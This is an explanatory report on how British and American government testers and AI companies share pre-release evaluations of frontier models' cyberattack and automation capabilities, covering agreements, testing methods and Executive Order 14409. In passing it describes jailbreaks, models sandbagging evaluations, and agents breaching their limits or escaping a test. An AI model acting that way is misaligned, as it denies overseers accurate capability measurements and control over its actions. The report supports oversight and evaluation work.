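# How governments and AI companies share evaluations of cyberattack and automation capabilities

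## What is tested, who tests it and what is shared

Government scientists in Britain have tested private companies' most capable AI models since November 2023, and scientists in the United States government began soon afterwards. They often test a model before any customer can use it. They test whether it can attack other computer systems and whether it can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They also test for other dangers, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Companies take part by agreement, and according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, they work with the American testers "on a voluntary basis".

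The companies own the models and know them best. Governments have secret information about how hostile states and criminals break into networks, and they have their own networks to protect.

### Models, agents and flaws in software

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By itself, it only turns input into output, mostly text. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and to a program that passes the result of each step back to the model so it can choose the next. Engineers call that program and its tools scaffolding. With better scaffolding, the same model can finish tasks it failed before.

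Companies safeguard their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. The developer of an open-weight model has few ways to keep safeguards in place, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it.

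A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner never meant to allow, and an exploit is the code or series of inputs that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Finding one flaw is seldom enough to take over a company's network. The intruder gets onto one machine, steals a password there, uses it to reach a second machine, and works towards an administrator's account. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore look at several skills: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, and automating the work that connects them. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, which is why nobody proposes simply training that skill out of the models.

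Automation is harder to define. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. People worry most about the automation of AI research, because a model that could do its developers' work could speed up the development of later models and any dangers they bring. Cyberattack and automation capabilities overlap, since an agent that breaks into a network over many hours without human direction shows both.

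### The testers and the companies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models for the British government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on how to defend themselves, helps UK AISI design realistic tests and issues warnings based on the results. For example, after a test in late 2026, the NCSC's deputy technology chief urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

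CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name followed an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its job as the companies' main government contact for testing stayed much the same through both changes. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader.

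Two other American agencies matter. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key part in the voluntary testing programme the government set up in 2026, though the agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps federal departments and operators of essential services such as power and water defend their systems.

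Most of the models tested come from OpenAI (the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Microsoft, which also has an agreement with CAISI, builds its own models and sells access to other companies' models. The best-known tester outside government is METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons and studies how agents behave when they work alone. Independent testers like METR depend on the companies' goodwill. The Associated Press observed that companies can limit these testers' access or do without them.

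### What companies mean by "High" and "Critical"

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have written frameworks that set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far more than most ordinary cybercrime causes.

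In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

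For self-improvement, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

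A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI first applied the Critical level on 1 September 2026, to the cyber abilities of a model named Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses the same two cybersecurity conditions as the 2025 framework.

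These definitions leave OpenAI to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A government's findings can inform that decision. AISI said early on that governments and companies needed a shared standard for thresholds and for what should happen when a model crosses one.

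### One evaluation, from access to publication

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, is the fullest public description of how a government runs one. Staff do much of the work before the model arrives, including choosing the tasks, setting the scoring rules and outlining the report, because a company about to release a model may leave them very little time.

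AISI asks for access to the version that customers will get and to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, give the model further training for particular tasks, and hold technical talks with the company's own testers. American practice is similar. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. Safeguards are removed because a model's refusal to attack a network does not show whether it could, and the refusal will not stop a criminal with a good jailbreak or a state that has stolen the model.

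AISI protects companies' confidential information by giving each company and each pre-release test a code name and limiting which of its own staff may know the details. It also wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, since a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to answer them.

What happens next depends on how worrying the first results are. AISI described three tiers:

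- A light round of automated tests takes a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If that round suggests a real increase in a dangerous capability, staff spend another week or two devising better prompts and tools by hand and studying individual successes and failures.
- A large jump calls for several weeks of work by outside experts, and sometimes for a study of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search.

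Agents are usually tested with "capture the flag" challenges, in which they must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Cyber ranges are bigger, simulated networks that testers can attack safely. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an agent starts on an outside machine with no password for the company's systems and must recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division. AISI planted no route for the agent to find.

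Such a task is easy to score because the agent either has the password data or does not. But when every model fails, a pass or fail result gives little warning of growing capability, so testers also award partial marks for the stages reached. They grade written answers against a marking scheme, often using another AI model, which AISI calibrates against human experts. Testers then compare the scores with those of people or earlier models, because a score of, say, 40 per cent means very little on its own.

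Testers report their findings to the company. When they are testing safeguards, the company repairs the flaws they find, the testers attack the repaired version, and the process repeats. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings over one summer and more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI on flaws in the protections against biological misuse. Findings also pass through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several US government agencies.

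Governments also decide how much to tell the public. In February 2024 techUK (2024), a trade association, summarised the British position: the institute would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish selected results without commercial secrets or details that bear on national security. There is less on record about the American position. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

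### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a task may still be able to complete it with different prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much from a model as a determined attacker could. In December 2026 the institute made the same point about Zero Energy, saying that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework proposes to deal with this either by improving elicitation or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability instead of using the measured score.

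Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the result overstates the model's ability, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Old test problems may also be in a model's training data. OpenAI worried about this with one of its tests for Astra and built a new set from more recently disclosed flaws. A range can also be easier to attack than a real network. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router let the agents reach protected machines more directly than AISI had intended. A score is therefore a lower bound on how well an agent can do the task as the testers set it, but not on how often it would succeed against a bank with security staff on duty all night.

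### Access, results, incidents and help for defenders

"Sharing evaluations" between AI companies and governments can mean at least four different things, and a company may do one freely and another reluctantly.

Access to a model lets government staff test it themselves. Sharing test results takes fewer resources for everyone, but the recipient has to trust how the sender ran the tests. Companies and governments can share results with each other or publish them.

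Incident reports are separate from evaluations because they describe what a model has actually done. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduced the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set on it, without being instructed to by its operator or an attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example if an agent escapes a test and breaks into someone else's network. Legally required reports of cybersecurity incidents go to CISA, while the agencies only ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA.

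Help for defenders means giving the people who protect networks something they can use before attackers have the equivalent. It may be early access to a powerful model for trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators, or private notice to a software maintainer that a model has found a flaw. Plain advice, such as the NCSC publishes, also counts. Defenders can benefit from all of this without seeing test scores.

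### How to judge whether the cooperation works

Cooperation between governments and AI companies is worth having if it leads to changes beyond signed agreements and completed tests, and there are six changes to look for. Governments should know more about what the models can do than they would have learned from company announcements. Companies should fix the faults that outside testers find. They should also sometimes delay a release, restrict it or change its safeguards because of a test. After an incident, the people at risk should hear about it in time to act. Defenders should close holes in their systems sooner than they otherwise would have. Finally, the public should learn enough to judge whether these changes are happening. This last goal conflicts with the others most often, because secrecy protects both the tests and the networks.

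Agreements, orders and company frameworks show what the parties promised or what an official may demand, but provide little evidence of whether anyone complied. Controlled tests are the best evidence of what a model can do under known conditions. They can also show that a repaired safeguard resists the attack that used to defeat it, but not that a government acted on the result or that a hospital's network became safer.

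Evidence that government testing leads to fixes has to come from reports of particular cases, and it matters who writes them. OpenAI reports that in 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that a government tester can get a fault repaired quickly. But the episode reflects well on OpenAI, and companies have less reason to publish cases in which they ignored a warning.

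## How companies agreed to give governments access, 2023 to May 2026

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. According to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023), he also said Britain was putting £100 million into a team of experts to do the work. The phrase "early or priority access" left open which models the companies would hand over, how long before release, and what they would do if the experts found something wrong. Over the next three years several companies agreed in writing to let governments test models before release, but there is still no public answer to what a company must do after a bad result.

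### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

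The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists eight promises. In the first, the companies agreed to arrange red-teaming of every major new model, in which their own staff and outside experts attack the model to find weaknesses. The testers would check whether the model could help someone find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also said they would work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and that they would publish a report on each significant new model.

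The commitments gave governments no right to test models. They covered only models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also set no common tests or benchmarks, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Two companies could therefore both meet the commitments and produce results that were not comparable.

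On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed government testing of AI models with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries" before and after release, and planned to share results with other countries where they could do so safely. No company committed to providing a particular model by a particular date, or to delaying a release because of a test.

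Later accounts described the deal as firmer than it was. China Daily, summarizing a Financial Times report from February 2024, wrote that the companies had signed commitments to submit their software to British tests and potentially to change it if the testers found faults. The Bletchley statement contains neither promise. The words "developed within their countries" were also awkward for Britain, because most of the companies it wanted to test were American.

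Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the models due in 2024.

### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three days before the Bletchley statement. It went further than the voluntary promises by requiring companies to report to the government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than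 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A company had to report its training plans, how it protected its model's parameters against theft, and how the model did in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the company had to include the results of "any" red-teaming it had done on four subjects:

- making it easier to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them
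- using software to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

This part of the order covered the results of "any" tests, so a company that had run none on these subjects had no results to report. It also did not let government staff test a model themselves. Officials would have learned what the companies already knew, which is useful, but not whether the companies had tested well.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Government access to unreleased models depended on agreements that Biden's officials had made with two companies in summer 2024, not on the order, and Trump's officials kept those agreements.

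### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but they were much more specific than anything the companies had agreed to in 2023.

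The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. Late that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on both. These tests are better evidence of access than the memoranda, because they show that both companies handed over a model before releasing it.

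In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House (2024) directed the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute would examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such capabilities. It would give its findings to the developer and the president's national security adviser, along with any fixes it thought appropriate before release.

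The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year, summarising the findings, saying whether it had thought fixes necessary, and assessing how well those fixes worked. These reports would settle much of the argument over whether the testing changes anything, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them.

The institute would lead the unclassified tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department took charge of nuclear risks. Any agency that tested a model had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

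The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to bring these agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new test methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

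### The international network's exercises

The taskforce launched on the first day of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first meeting, in San Francisco, MeriTalk reported. The network is a group of government-backed testing bodies. By then, American, British and Singaporean testers had led its first joint exercise, in which several institutes ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared the results. A 2025 exercise covered agents, and UK AISI led the cybersecurity part.

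Exercises like these matter because small differences in prompts or settings can change a score, and governments can't rely on each other's results until they know by how much. But Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so the institutes could run it without asking Meta. The network's work on it therefore provides evidence about how well governments can agree on methods, but little about what a company will let them see before a launch.

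### Complaints about access in Britain

The British institute and AI companies were arguing about access within months of the institute's launch. In February 2024, according to China Daily's account of the Financial Times report, companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults. People close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of a test, and urged the institute to work faster. The government replied that if it found risks, it would expect developers to act on them before release.

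The complaint about speed was understandable. The institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), said in *AI Safety Institute* that it had taken on only 23 technical researchers by then, and he hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Even so, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that, according to officials, it had tested 16 models by November 2024. The institute named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on tests. It also tests models that are already public, so the total does not show how often companies gave it access before release.

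The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw a more basic problem than timing. In *Safety first?* it argued that testers will struggle to tell whether a system has dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw if they can only observe how it behaves and don't know what data went into it. Many of the evaluators it interviewed said current practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators. UK AISI's tests also have no pass or fail result, because the institute does not formally label any system "safe" or "unsafe", as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted.

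Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, led to the most public complaint about late access. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models, but when Fortune asked whether either government's institute had received this one, a spokesperson did not say (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). The company replied that it had shared the model with UK AISI, but it had done so only after release. Both sides could claim to be right because Google had never published a promise to hand over each model by a set date.

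The British government has also signed memoranda with individual companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The memoranda cover the use of AI in public services as well as work with UK AISI, and they are not legally binding.

A later case showed how much access still depended on the company. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. This could have been a single decision, because, according to the same article, Anthropic had provided an earlier Mythos model in April and UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. According to Semafor's *Anthropic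 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), people in Britain feared that Washington would become the only government to review frontier models. The Bletchley statement does little to address that fear, since it leaves each government responsible for models developed in its own country.

### New names and a turn towards security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, re-established the American institute as CAISI. He presented this as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

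Both institutes were already testing for cyberattack skills, so the change is easier to see in what the Americans dropped. Under the memorandum of October 2024, the American institute was to consider, where appropriate, risks to privacy and freedom of expression, as well as discrimination and bias. NIST mentioned none of these in its announcement of May 2026. It said the purposes of testing were to support voluntary product improvements and to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition".

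The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set much of this agenda. It called for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It also called for assessments of rival countries' AI systems to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence. The administration had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, but it wanted the testing that Biden's officials had started, as long as participation was voluntary.

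### The agreements of 5 May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* put the number of companies covered at five. Meta and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are not among them, although SecureWorld wrote that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

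The agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release. Testing after release is useful because companies keep adjusting models and their safeguards. Staff from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as they did before.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute was responsible for unclassified tests and other agencies for classified ones. Classified testing lets officials try a company's model on problems based on secret knowledge of how states break into networks, without revealing that knowledge. But the public is even less likely to hear the results. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI also began working with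 OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data private.

The companies had practical reasons to sign. The announcement came a day after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews before release, and SecureWorld named Anthropic's Mythos model as the cause. The White House later issued Executive Order 14409, which created a classified test for advanced models but did not require licenses for them. SecureWorld argued that companies help define what counts as safe AI by taking part. It quoted Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck, who said that taking part "signals responsibility" and also increases demand for security products.

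CAISI was in a weak position. It had no permanent legal standing, and its previous director, Collin Burns, had lasted four days. SecureWorld reported that he was forced out after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Such a tester may find it hard to insist on something a large company does not want to do.

### What the public cannot see

CAISI has not published its agreements with the five companies. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported in 2026 that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or any controls it expected to impose on models because of test results. Outsiders therefore don't know how many days before a release a company must hand over its model, or whether it may refuse a particular test. They also can't tell what Anthropic and OpenAI gained or lost in their renegotiated agreements.

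Most results are missing too. NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations but does not break that figure down by company or year, or say how many took place before release. The figure is good evidence that the testing is real and regular, but it does not show how many of the tests led to fixes.

Protecting the tests and the networks is a good reason to keep some results secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the terms of an agreement. Nobody could break into a network by knowing that a company must wait two weeks for a test, or that it must answer a serious finding in writing before releasing the model.

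Companies have described some faults that government testers found in their safeguards, and say they fixed them. Five companies promised the American government access, and the joint tests of 2024 show that at least two of them gave it. Neither the agreements nor the tests show that any company delayed or changed a release because of what the testers found, which people close to the companies were asking about in February 2024.

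## Executive Order 14409 and the classified test for advanced models

White House officials, alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview, were already discussing a bigger role for the government when CAISI announced its new agreements on 5 May 2026. In April, Anthropic had given the model to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to everyone, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers, and to design a way for developers to give the government early access to the most capable ones.

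### How 90 days became 30

At the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, met with technology and security companies and then, separately, with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the safety of models that federal, state and local governments use. White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same week. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without blocking their release.

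Tom's Hardware mentions reports of an unsigned early draft that would have made the review mandatory. On 21 May, Trump declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had objected to it.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a window of up to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the shorter window the most significant change in the final text and a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials worried about regulation. Both concerns appear in the order's opening section, which rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and warns of "new national security considerations".

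### What Section 3 says

Section 3 of the order covers advanced models in less than two pages of the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and Defense Department officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST has a say in designing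 the process, through the commerce secretary, but the NSA's director is not required to consult it when deciding whether a model qualifies.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could automate AI research but was mediocre at breaking into networks would fall outside the order's definition, even if its developer considered it dangerous.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

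The order does not require developers to request an evaluation. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless argued that "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the order tells the agency to build its benchmark. This is partly right, since the NSA does not need a developer's request to test a model that is already on sale. But the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, and a designation by itself imposes no duties. A company can therefore withhold a covered model until launch day without breaking any rule in Section 3.

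The choice of trusted partners could become more contentious than the testing. Mondaq noted that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan that spring to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to about 200 organisations. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in these choices could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and the company had sued.

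Section 3 states that it does not authorise officials to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits what officials can do under Section 3, but not under other laws. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, and lifted them on 30 June. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If an official leaked a company's unreleased model, the company would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

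### When the 30 days start and end

The order sets the window for government access at up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", and it does not require anyone to postpone a launch. Many accounts wrongly count the window from the public release, which comes later. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts access 30 days before the planned public release, and Breaking Defense wrote of 30 days "prior to publication".

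Suppose a company has a model that it wants infrastructure operators to have two months before the public, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The company asks whether the model is covered |
| 18 December 2026 | The NSA's director designates it |
| 2 January 2027 | Government testers get access |
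| 1 February 2027 | Trusted partners get access |
| 1 April 2027 | The public gets access |

The 30 days end on 1 February, two months before the public launch. The government first sees the model 89 days before the public does, nearly as long as the window in the draft that Trump refused to sign. A 90-day window ending on 1 February would have opened on 3 November, perhaps before the company had finished training the model.

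If the company finishes its work by 2 January, the government can test the model while the company makes its own last checks, and the review causes no delay. If the work runs until 20 January, the company can either give the government 12 days and still release the model to partners on 1 February, or give the full 30 days and move the partner release to 19 February. If a company skips the partner stage, it is harder to tell when the government's review should start, because the order then provides no date to count back from.

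The review could still slow a launch. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision, so a company that waits for one may lose weeks before the 30 days begin. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials have encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. Testing a late version gives a more accurate picture of what customers will get, but it leaves the company less time to fix problems before its planned release date.

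### The framework the White House will not publish

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The next day, staff went through the finished framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Forlini (2026) also lists Microsoft in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

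The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read the framework. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework is not classified, "but it is not public either". A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That applies to any unclassified government document and does not explain why the White House chose to withhold this one.

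Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios anonymously. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part.

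Under the order, whether a model is covered depends on a cyber threshold, but the description Axios obtained refers to national security risks in general. Either the framework is broader than the order or the sources summarised it loosely, and nobody can check which without the framework's text.

The secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms not invited to the briefing might decline a review they know too little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. If the framework does exclude open models, their developers have less need to know its procedures, but they would still benefit from knowing where the boundary lies. A smaller company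 with a closed model is worse off, because its next model might cross the threshold and it hasn't seen the rules that its larger competitors have read.

Allied governments are in a similar position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters particularly to Britain because, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, outsiders could not tell whether the American framework was part of the reason.

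### Who has joined, as of 4 December 2026

Neither the White House nor the NSA has published a list of participants. Some companies were sharing models with the government before the framework existed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta, but this does not show that it had such access.

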